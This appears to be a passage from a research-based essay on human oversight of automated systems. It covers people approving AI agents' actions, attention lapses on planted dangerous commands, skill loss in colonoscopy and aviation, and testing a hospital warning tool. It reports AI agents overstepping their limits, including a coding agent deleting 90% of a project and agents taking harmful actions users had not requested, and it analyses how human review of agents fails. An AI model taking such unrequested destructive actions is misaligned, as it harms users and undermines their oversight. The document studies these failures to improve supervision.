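Approving an excess action isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve or reject each action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would want. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the excess actions. Some of those approvals may also have been deliberate, from people who would have wanted the travel insurance anyway. Nobody was spending their own money.

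If every excess action counts as an error, the people who approved each action caught about 60% of the errors (*c*). They refused about 6% of the necessary actions (*f*). By the break-even condition, such a reviewer prevents more mistakes than they cause only if more than about 9% of the agent's actions are excessive. In the experiment, 39% were. If an agent oversteps once in 50 actions, this kind of review is worthwhile only if missing an excess action does at least about five times as much harm as refusing a necessary one.

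A session of 18 requests over about 11 minutes is too short to show attention wearing out. Anthropic ran a longer test in which each paid tester met a planted dangerous command. Testers who met the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests caught it about 5% of the time. An automatic classifier tried on the same commands did equally well early and late, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

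Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most requests, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so eliminating fatigue would have left most of the problem in place.

### Why people stop checking

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request for approval didn't tell the user enough to decide. Faults in the AI model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, and faults in the software around it, such as its filters and permission settings, to 218. (One report can have several causes.)

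So in most of these cases the user had switched the requests off, rather than reading one and misjudging it. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning the protection off was defensible for that one task, but it stayed off after the task was over.

Unclear requests are a separate problem, because an operator can read them carefully and still not know what a command will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. In another case, a user told the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a line of code that combined a check, the edit and a search. The prompt also offered an option to stop asking about that editing command altogether.

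These counts don't measure how often review fails. People rarely file a bug report about a deletion they refused, so the collection leaves out most of the cases where review worked.

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about their habits. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing enough similar requests. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

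About 77% of the same people also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for requests they didn't expect. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overestimate their own care. Anthropic's testers, whose behaviour was recorded, missed most of the commands that a careful reader should have stopped.

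An operator who approves without looking may be tired, but other explanations are possible and call for different responses. The table shows how one might tell them apart.

| Cause | When the operator misses errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More often after many requests, less often after a rest | Breaks and fewer requests |
| Habit | More often on requests that look familiar, even after a rest | Making dangerous requests look different |
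| Unclear requests | As often on the first request as on the hundredth | Showing what the action will do |
| Time pressure | More often near a deadline | Allowing more time per request |
| Justified trust | Rarely, because the operator skips only what has proved safe | Nothing, until the agent or the task changes |

Operators can be justified in supervising a reliable agent less closely. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, and 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Suppose an operator has checked 500 requests to read files in such an environment and found all of them harmless. If future requests are similar, the share of harmful ones is probably below 0.6%, and reading each one is a poor use of time. This reasoning holds only if the operator actually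 checked the requests. An operator who approved all 500 unread knows only that no harm has come to light, which is much weaker evidence when the harm could be hard to notice, such as a leaked password.

Either fatigue or habit could explain the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. Giving some testers a break before the planted command would help distinguish the two, because rest should restore a tired person's attention but do little to stop someone from clicking out of habit.

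### Months of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's use of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased. New users stopped the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

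One interpretation is that people become complacent. Each session without a problem makes the next check seem less necessary, and a user who never looks at individual actions has fewer chances to learn how the agent fails. Data from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models give some reason for concern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot later.

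Anthropic prefers the more hopeful interpretation that experienced users monitor more selectively. A new user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

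More interruptions by the public are interpreted as a good sign, but so are fewer interventions by the staff. Both interpretations could be right, since the staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct. But if either a rise or a fall can be reassuring, the count alone is a poor measure of how well people supervise.

The interruption rate could also rise without anyone watching more closely. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions where they approve each action, and 21% in sessions where they approve everything automatically, because interrupting is then their only way to stop the agent. Suppose also that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If the share of automatic sessions grows from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. The 1% and 21% rates are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's figures with no change in how closely people watch in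 either kind of session.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons and found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

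Above all, usage data don't include the errors that users missed. If two people each supervise 100 turns, ten of which contain a mistake, and each interrupts nine times, both have an interruption rate of 9%. But one may have interrupted only at mistakes and caught 90% of them, while the other interrupted because the agent was slow and caught none.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that often may have been more willing to trust it in their first week. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code at the time asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

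Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, gives the hopeful reading some support. It found that experts in the subject delegated more than novices, with each message setting off about 12 agent actions rather than five. Experts also recovered better when sessions ran into trouble, reaching a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices were far more likely to give up without producing any code.

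However, knowing a subject is different from having used a tool for months. Claude rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round, so part of the link between expertise and good supervision is built into the measure. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether the work held up after the session ended.

A growing number of users may no longer see permission requests at all. Anthropic found that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. These users can still interrupt the agent or review its work afterwards, but either way they have to notice problems without being prompted.

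### Lasting loss of skill

An operator who has lost a skill may not notice until the machine fails or makes a mistake they would once have caught.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Among 19 experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

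The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. For example, the mix of patients may have changed, and older patients have more growths. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded. Three months is also too short to show that a loss lasts.

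Even if detection really does fall, the cause might be reduced effort rather than lost skill. A doctor who is used to a machine's help may search less thoroughly when working alone, but still be able to search as well as before if reminded to. Sánchez similarly suggests that the cause could be behavioural or organisational. Patients are worse off either way, but reduced effort should be much easier to reverse than lost skill.

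The closest later test found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured a slightly different outcome, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

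| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain after the AI was removed, but that remaining gain disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed 299 of the group's 678 procedures before the AI was introduced but 56 of the group's 476 after it was removed, so the group's final detection rate mostly reflects colleagues who already found polyps more often. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using the AI neither improved nor damaged the doctors' unaided performance.

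That conclusion is a little stronger than the data. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large a loss as the Polish one, and a rise to about 31%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose anything. They averaged about 180 colonoscopies each with the AI, which is little evidence about a doctor who uses it for ten years. Because the study was planned in advance, the doctors also knew that their results without AI would count.

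*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, fairly calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided detection, but it isn't yet enough to assume that it will decline.

Training with AI might even improve operators' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI detection performed better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the difference.

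People in aviation have worried about this problem for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

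This fits the Polish finding. Steering the colonoscope through the bowel is like controlling the aircraft, and a doctor who uses AI still does it in every procedure. Noticing a small growth is more like noticing a failed cockpit instrument, and this is the part that the AI takes over. The study of pilots didn't test the same pilots before they had used automation, so its evidence that thinking skills fade is indirect.

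If the pattern holds more widely, someone who supervises a coding agent might still be able to write a program by hand but get worse at keeping track of how a large system fits together. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the pilot study tested anything like this. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, while few people who supervise AI agents are tested in a similar way.

### Remedies

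Reducing the number of requests has the most evidence behind it, but the evidence doesn't fully support its advocates' hope that people who answer fewer requests will look harder at each one. In Yan's experiment, the AI filter removed eight harmless requests and left all seven excess actions among the remaining ten. People who used the filter still approved 46% of the excess actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. The session was short, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve, but the result gives no sign that people looked harder at the remaining requests.

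The benefit is clearer when software takes over some of the checking or makes mistakes easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer decisions from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before, in 99% of tasks. In eight of 11 further tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's final review, where a tired user could still approve them without checking carefully.

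Anthropic found a similar advantage for auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work might have preferred manual approval, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular recipient. This would address the main weakness of the rules in the experiment, which were too broad for people to commit to. But if the user had stopped reading requests before approving them, the system would turn careless approvals into a permanent permission. Asking the user to confirm the rule helps only if they read that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

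The flight simulation in which ten minutes of manual work improved people's detection of later failures directly supports rotation. Anthropic's figures suggest a limit to what rotation can achieve when people approve an agent's actions. If an employer replaced each reviewer after 50 requests, and the new reviewer started as fresh as the testers did, the catch rate would return to about 17%. That is more than three times the 5% rate, but still bad. The new reviewer would also have to work out what the agent had been doing, which takes time and may cause errors.

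The Polish study raises a doubt about the usual answer to skill loss, which is regular practice without the machine. In the three months after the AI arrived, its doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without it, or about 11 a month each, and detection fell in these procedures. If the fall was real, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. This may be because practice needs to target the skills that fade, as the pilot study suggests. For example, an hour of hand-flying in clear weather with the map display on does little for a pilot's ability to navigate without the display.

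Practising without AI can also put patients at risk. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital with similar results asked doctors to work without AI one day a week, they would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients they saw that day. The hospital would be accepting that known loss to protect against an uncertain loss of skill. Doctors can instead practise on recorded or simulated cases, where no patient depends on the answer and they can find out immediately what they missed.

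There is better evidence that planted errors can measure people's alertness than that they can improve it. Without them, the testers in Anthropic's test would have looked like conscientious people approving mostly safe commands. But each tester saw only one, so the test can't show whether seeing them regularly keeps people alert. To find out, an employer could plant errors for half of its reviewers and tell them each time what they had missed, then compare how many real errors the two halves caught over the following months.

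Planted errors could also settle the argument over Claude Code's experienced users. A developer would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the sessions of consenting users, some new and some with hundreds of past sessions. If the true catch rates were as far apart as 17% and 5%, about 100 planted commands per group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The developer would have to count commands that users caught by any means, including interruptions and later review. Otherwise, experienced users who let the agent run and check its work at the end would seem to catch nothing.

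## At which stage of a system's life can the risk be found and reduced?

Planted errors show how well people supervise a machine they already use. By then the organisation has bought the machine and built its routines around it, so a serious problem is expensive to fix. Some researchers would therefore look for problems much earlier. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that some AI projects are doomed before anyone writes any code, because the task requires better performance than the available data can support.

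Others put more trust in watching people use the system. The developers of Joint Activity Testing write in AI Frontiers that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict how they will perform in the real world. The National Academies' report on human-AI teaming also calls for better testing, but predicts that users will discover some problems during real operations whatever the system's developers do.

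Neither side thinks that one stage is enough, so in practice they disagree about where to spend limited time and money. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sensibly recommends good practice at every phase from conception to maintenance, but such general guidance doesn't help a hospital that can't afford everything decide what to do first.

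The stage at which a risk can be found and reduced depends largely on the kind of problem. Early analysis can find problems that follow from known facts, such as how often patients on a ward deteriorate, but it can't establish how often a busy nurse will notice a wrong score. The table covers six stages in the life of an invented tool that alerts nurses when a patient seems likely to deteriorate.

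| Stage | Question | Method | What it produces | Decision | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Would a realistic tool help on this ward? | Observing and interviewing nurses; AI Mismatch matrices | Expected numbers of alerts and likely costs of errors | Whether to build or buy the tool, and for which ward | How nurses will react to alerts |
| Design | How could each exchange between nurse and tool fail? | Early failure analysis | A list of failures with causes and effects | Thresholds, displays and backup procedures | How often each failure happens |
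| Testing | Can nurses use the tool, and do they recover when it is wrong? | Usability tests; Joint Activity Testing | Confusing features; performance with good and bad predictions | Whether to redesign, reject or try the tool | The pressures of a real shift |
| Introduction | Does the tool help patients here? | Silent running, field observation, randomised trials | Local alert figures and patient outcomes | Whether to expand, change or stop | Slow changes over years |
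| Daily use | Is the team getting worse? | Monitoring of overrides and near misses; incident review | Trends, and explanations of particular failures | Whether to retrain staff, change workloads or suspend the tool | Errors that nobody notices |
| Update or withdrawal | What will change for the nurses? | Replaying past cases; repeat tests with nurses | A comparison of old and new errors | Whether to release, delay or withdraw | Situations absent from the test cases |

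### Choosing the task

Suppose the tool raises an alert for 80% of the patients who deteriorate (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Here is what it does for 1,000 patients on each of two wards:

| | General ward | High-dependency ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| True alerts | 16 | 160 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
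| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 67% |
| Deteriorating patients with no alert | 4 | 40 |
| Risk for a patient with no alert | 1 in 222 | 1 in 19 |

The tool is right about nine times in ten on both wards, so its accuracy doesn't show how different the nurses' jobs would be. On the general ward, accuracy is also misleading, because a tool that never raised an alert would be right 98% of the time.

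Nurses on the general ward would get about six false alerts for every true one, so they might soon stop hurrying to respond. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, they would spend 71 minutes checking alerts for every deteriorating patient they found, compared with 15 minutes on the high-dependency ward. Nurses on the high-dependency ward would have good reason to trust an alert, but much less reason to trust the absence of one. The hospital might therefore set a higher threshold for alerts on the general ward, and require regular rounds on the high-dependency ward whatever the scores.

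This calculation takes a few minutes and needs no software, which is a strong argument for doing it before buying anything. It assumes that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards, which may not be true. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, a review of hospital AI, describes an Austrian tool for predicting delirium that sometimes did worse on patients with few previous hospital stays, because their records contained less data.

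Somebody has to visit the wards to find out what else differs between them. The National Academies recommend field observation and interviews to establish the "context of use", which includes who the users are, how people and machines divide the work, and what situations can arise. At a June 2024 session of the National Academies' workshop on AI risk management, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University suggested involving domain experts even earlier, to define success before anyone develops the tool. For example, nurses might say that they already know which patients are sick but need help getting a doctor to come, in which case a more accurate score would do little for them.

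The AI Mismatch method helps a team compare the performance it can realistically expect with the performance the task requires. Saxena and colleagues developed it from 774 cases: 261 cases of harm drawn from incident databases and earlier research, 449 industry case studies and about 64 widely used applications. They left out deliberate misuse because they wanted cases where a system caused harm even though people used it as intended.

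The result was seven three-by-three grids, with the riskiest combinations marked in red. Three grids cover the main judgements: whether the system will perform well enough to be useful, whether it will work worse for some groups where that matters, and how serious its errors will be. The other four help a team make those judgements by covering the quality of the data, important facts missing from the model, how many errors users expect and can tolerate, and how hard errors are to detect and correct.

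Saxena and colleagues illustrate the grids with two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. One helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment, so an error could separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger. The other, Hello Baby, identifies parents of newborns who might benefit from support. Parents can decline the support, and families the system misses can still use other services. Moderate performance is therefore enough for Hello Baby but not for the hotline tool, even though their data have similar faults.

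The hospital has a similar choice, which it can make without changing the software. If nurses use high scores to make extra visits, a mediocre tool can still do some good. But the tool has to be excellent if managers use low scores to cancel routine visits, because every patient it misses then loses a safeguard.

All the evidence for the grids is retrospective. Saxena and colleagues applied them to six systems whose results were already public, and it is easier to put a system in a red square after it has failed. They call the work preliminary and say the grids describe risk rather than prescribe what to do. In a better test, several teams would rate proposed systems before development, and researchers would check whether the teams agreed and which systems later caused harm.

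### Looking for failures in the design

Once the hospital knows what it wants the tool to do, it can ask what could go wrong between the nurse and the tool. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) sets out a five-step method for this. "Left-shifting" means moving work earlier on a project's timeline.

Analysts draw a diagram of the task with a separate lane for each person or machine. The diagram treats each one as going through a cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. These cycles can run at very different speeds. For example, a tool might recalculate a score every few minutes, while a nurse looks at it every few hours. The analysts mark every point where one person or machine passes something to another, apply a general list of possible failures to each point, and rewrite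 those failures to fit the particular system. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues suggest six questions about a machine's output. Applied to the warning tool, they might reveal problems like these:

| Property | Possible failure on the ward |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool misses one deteriorating patient in five. |
| Bias | It misses more patients whose medical records are short. |
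| Variability | The same readings produce different scores at different times. |
| Stability | A score that wavers around the threshold turns the alert on and off. |
| Uncertainty | A score based on one old blood test looks as reliable as one based on 20 recent readings. |
| Robustness | The tool gives a teenager a score although its developers trained it only on adults. |

A separate set of questions concerns how people will use the output. They may use it as the designer intended, rely on it for something it can't do, ignore it or deliberately abuse it. Comparing the two sets can reveal problems that neither would reveal alone. For example, an unstable alert is a technical fault, but its worst effect may be that nurses learn to wait to see whether it goes away.

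Some of these failures have simple remedies. To stop the alert from flickering, a designer could turn it on when the score reaches 60 and off only when it falls below 50. The display could also show how old the readings are. Such changes cost little at this stage, though Larwood and colleagues don't measure how much money early analysis saves or how much harm it prevents.

Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They based it on an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to let an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency land earlier. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. This could lead the controller to ignore the AI in future, or to accept its recommendations without understanding them.

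The diagram can't show which of these will happen, and the remedies differ. A controller who ignores the AI might need to see evidence that it is right, while one who accepts everything needs a reason to stop and check. Designers could prepare for both, but on a system with 50 such branches they would need to know which were common. Like STPA, the method produces a list without estimating how likely each item is.

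Larwood and colleagues don't test whether analysts who use their method find more failures than analysts who don't. A developer could check this by giving the same design to two teams, only one of which uses the method, and comparing the failures each team lists with the problems found later. For now, the method is a sensible checklist for a meeting between engineers and nurses. The nurses matter because an engineer may not know that staff silence alarms during handover.

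The National Academies cite research on successful clinical tools whose developers worked with users repeatedly while building them. This supports early collaboration but doesn't show that it made the tools succeed, because the research covered only successes and developers of failed tools may have consulted users too.

### Testing the tool with nurses

In a usability test, a researcher watches people try realistic tasks with the tool or a prototype. A nurse might have to find out why a patient's score rose, dismiss an alert or call a doctor. The test shows where people misread the display, click the wrong button or give up.

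A few participants are enough to find common problems. If a label confuses 30% of nurses, there is an 83% chance that it will confuse at least one in a group of five. But if a problem affects only one nurse in 50, the chance of seeing it among five is about 10%. Watching people also works better than asking them whether the tool helped. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which AI tools made software developers take 19% longer over their tasks, though they believed they had finished 20% faster. The tools have since improved greatly, but that doesn't suggest people have become better at judging their own speed.

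A display that is easy to use can still mislead people. A nurse could read a wrong score quickly and correctly, which would pass a usability test, and then neglect a sick patient because of it. Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* that the usual rules of thumb for usable software need additions, because machines increasingly behave like active participants in the work.

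Joint Activity Testing examines what happens when the score is wrong. For the warning tool, a test might go like this:

1. Researchers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, including cases where the tool did well, moderately and badly.
2. They choose a measure of performance, such as how well nurses' ratings separate emergencies from other cases, and a measure of challenge, such as how misleading the tool's prediction was.
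3. Nurses work through the cases, some with the tool and some without it.
4. The researchers plot performance against challenge for each arrangement and look for the point where it collapses.
5. The developers change the design and test it again.

Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the plots Joint Performance Graphs and calls a team brittle if its performance collapses under challenge. Averaging all the cases would hide such a collapse, as the researchers' study of nurses using a warning tool showed. A hospital can also use the graph to compare two displays that do equally well on easy cases but differ on hard ones.

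Suppose nurses respond correctly to 70% of cases without the tool, 90% when it makes a good prediction and 40% when it makes a misleading one. The tool then improves their average as long as fewer than 40% of its predictions are misleading. If the extra mistakes caused by misleading predictions do four times as much harm as other mistakes, the limit falls to about 14%. The test measures how well nurses respond to each kind of prediction, but not how often predictions are misleading on the ward. The hospital has to get that from its own records, so this kind of testing doesn't replace monitoring.

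The method's developers warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because every test misses some vulnerabilities and a patch can create new ones. They would rather use the results to help nurses recognise and recover from failures of any kind. This aim is reasonable, but the experiments on explanations and forced thinking show that it is hard to achieve.

Cost is the main obstacle to Joint Activity Testing. Its developers concede that it takes considerable planning and expertise, and is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of the algorithm alone. A test that takes 30 nurses two hours each would use 60 hours of staff time, or 720 hours a year if repeated for monthly updates, not counting preparation and analysis. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said that cost heavily influences which evaluations organisations choose.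 The developers are working on software and a step-by-step guide so that people without advanced statistical training can run simpler tests on early prototypes.

Their claim that testing teams is the only reliable way to predict real-world effects is too strong. They report that every test they ran revealed significant vulnerabilities, and that organisations used the results to accept, reject or further invest in a technology. They don't compare a test's predictions with what later happened on a ward. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo also hope to extrapolate to situations they haven't tested. But performance that declines steadily across ten cases could still collapse on the eleventh, and only further tests or real use would show it.

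*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues more broadly for testing teams, because developers work towards whatever a benchmark rewards, and a benchmark that excludes people gives them no reason to build an AI that asks its user good questions or helps the user learn. The paper's evidence that team testing is feasible comes from cooperative games. Testing is harder in a hospital, where it may take days to find out whether a nurse's decision was right, and people may still disagree.

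### Introducing the tool

The National Academies describe an AI system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as human specialists in controlled tests. But it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for social and environmental reasons that researchers discovered only in the field.

People cite this case to show that laboratory tests can't replace real use, but it also supports early fieldwork. The clinic study recommended observing clinics before and alongside technical evaluation, and someone who spent a week there before development might have found some of the same obstacles.

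A hospital can introduce the warning tool cautiously by running it silently at first. The tool calculates scores but doesn't show them to nurses, and the hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. This shows how many alerts the ward would have received and how many would have been false. It doesn't show how nurses would have reacted, so researchers still need to observe the nurses when the alerts go live.

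A randomised trial can then show whether patients benefit. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes such a trial of a warning system called CONCERN. When nurses suspect that something is wrong, they check a patient more often and at different times, and CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team. The researchers randomly assigned groups of patients instead of individuals, a method called cluster randomisation. This is useful for testing a warning tool, because a nurse who uses it for one patient can't easily ignore what it has taught them when caring for the next.

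According to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the CONCERN system reduced the risk of death by 35.6% and the risk of sepsis by 7.5% in a trial across two health systems. It also shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day. These outcomes are much better evidence of safety than a usability score or high accuracy. But the trial compared care with and without the whole system, so it doesn't show which design choices mattered.

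CONCERN's source of information could also be a weakness if managers told nurses to check patients with low scores less often. The nurses would then have fewer chances to become worried, and the score would lose the signal it depends on. A trial in which nurses kept their usual routines wouldn't reveal this.

Results without randomisation are harder to interpret. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that used another warning tool, the Epic Deterioration Index. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by about 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so differences between patients seem to explain part of the raw improvement.

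When the hospitals introduced the index, they also organised standardised rapid response teams with full staffing around the clock, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). Those teams might have saved lives without any AI, or the alerts might have been useless without them. A hospital that bought the index but left its night staffing unchanged couldn't count on the same result. To separate the effects, researchers could set up the teams at some hospitals first, then add the index one hospital at a time, in random order.

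### Monitoring daily use

After the trial, the hospital needs to know whether the benefit lasts. It could start by recording each alert that nurses dismiss, preferably with their reason, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Suppose nurses on the general ward dismiss 90 of their 114 alerts without visiting the patient. If all 90 were false, the nurses saved 15 hours, but if ten were true, they dismissed alerts for ten of the 16 patients the tool could have helped them find.

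It also has to look for failures that produced no alert. Emergency calls for patients with low scores and near misses, in which an error could have hurt someone but didn't, are good places to start. For example, a nurse might happen to walk past a patient without an alert and see that the patient is struggling to breathe.

*NAIL-G*, a framework for nursing, suggests tracking how many AI-related incidents and near misses staff report each quarter, how long the hospital takes to deal with them, and what share of AI recommendations nurses independently verify. These figures are easy to collect but can be misleading. A rise in reports could mean that there is more danger or that nurses have stopped fearing blame. Nurses can also tick a box that says "verified" without checking anything. Comparing reports with emergency calls, which happen whether or not anyone fills in a form, would help show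 why reports have risen.

When a patient is harmed, reviewers can reconstruct what the tool displayed, what the nurse could see and what else was happening on the ward. The National Academies recommend that organisations keep and routinely analyse a repository where users and supervisors record wrong, unusual or unexpected AI behaviour. Analysis might show, for example, that two odd scores on different wards, which had looked like chance, both came from patients with the same brand of monitor. But the repository contains only what people noticed, and reviewers who know how a case ended may overestimate how obvious the danger was.

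A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out at the National Academies workshop, so a successful warning tool can appear to fail. Suppose nurses respond to the 16 true alerts on the general ward and prevent eight of the patients from deteriorating. The records now show 12 deteriorations, only eight of which came after an alert. The tool's sensitivity appears to have dropped from 80% to 67%, and the share of alerts that were true from 14% to 7%. A manager might withdraw the tool because of these figures, even though it helped nurses prevent eight deteriorations.

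Retraining the tool on these records could do more damage. It would learn to associate such readings with good outcomes, and might stop raising alerts for patients who have them. The Austrian delirium tool had a related problem. Delirium was less common than its developers had expected, which affected how well predicted risks matched actual ones. According to the review, early warnings also complicate any analysis of performance when they lead to treatment.

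Narayanan recommended randomised trials that last for years. A hospital already convinced that alerts help patients may find it hard to justify withholding them for that long. It could instead test smaller changes, such as a different alert threshold or display, while every patient keeps some form of warning. Reviewers could also mark cases where treatment probably prevented a deterioration, although they would sometimes be guessing.

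### Updates and withdrawal

A predictive tool can get worse without anyone changing it, because the relationship between its input data and the outcome it predicts can change over time. The National Academies call this "concept drift". For example, a new treatment for sepsis could make a once-alarming set of readings much less dangerous. The National Academies propose a dedicated maintenance workforce for military AI, like the one that maintains aircraft, to check models' accuracy and decide when to retrain them.

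Retraining has its own risks. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* describes a procedure for choosing how to update a prediction model as it drifts, but notes that the procedure doesn't guarantee a clinically appropriate improvement. Even an improvement in accuracy can make a team perform worse if it changes which cases the tool gets wrong.

Suppose the old version is wrong 5% of the time, mostly when a blood test is missing. Nurses have learned this and catch 80% of its errors, so 1% of its answers are uncaught errors. The new version is wrong 3% of the time, but its errors involve patients whose medication keeps their heart rate steady. Nurses don't know this yet and catch only 20% of them, so 2.4% of its answers are uncaught errors. The developer can truthfully advertise a 40% lower error rate, even though more than twice as many errors reach patients.

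Monitoring data is slow to reveal such a problem. If an update cut the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, expected misses on the general ward would rise from four to eight per 1,000 patients. A hospital that investigates whenever it counts eight or more misses would have only a 58% chance of noticing the change after 1,000 patients. Running the new version on a few hundred past cases of deterioration would reveal the drop before it affected anyone.

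That replay shows which cases the new version gets wrong, but not what nurses will do about them. The National Academies therefore call for testing with users before each software update, particularly when it changes what the user sees or how the system behaves. They want the tests to show how easily people can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour, and how quickly technical staff can correct it.

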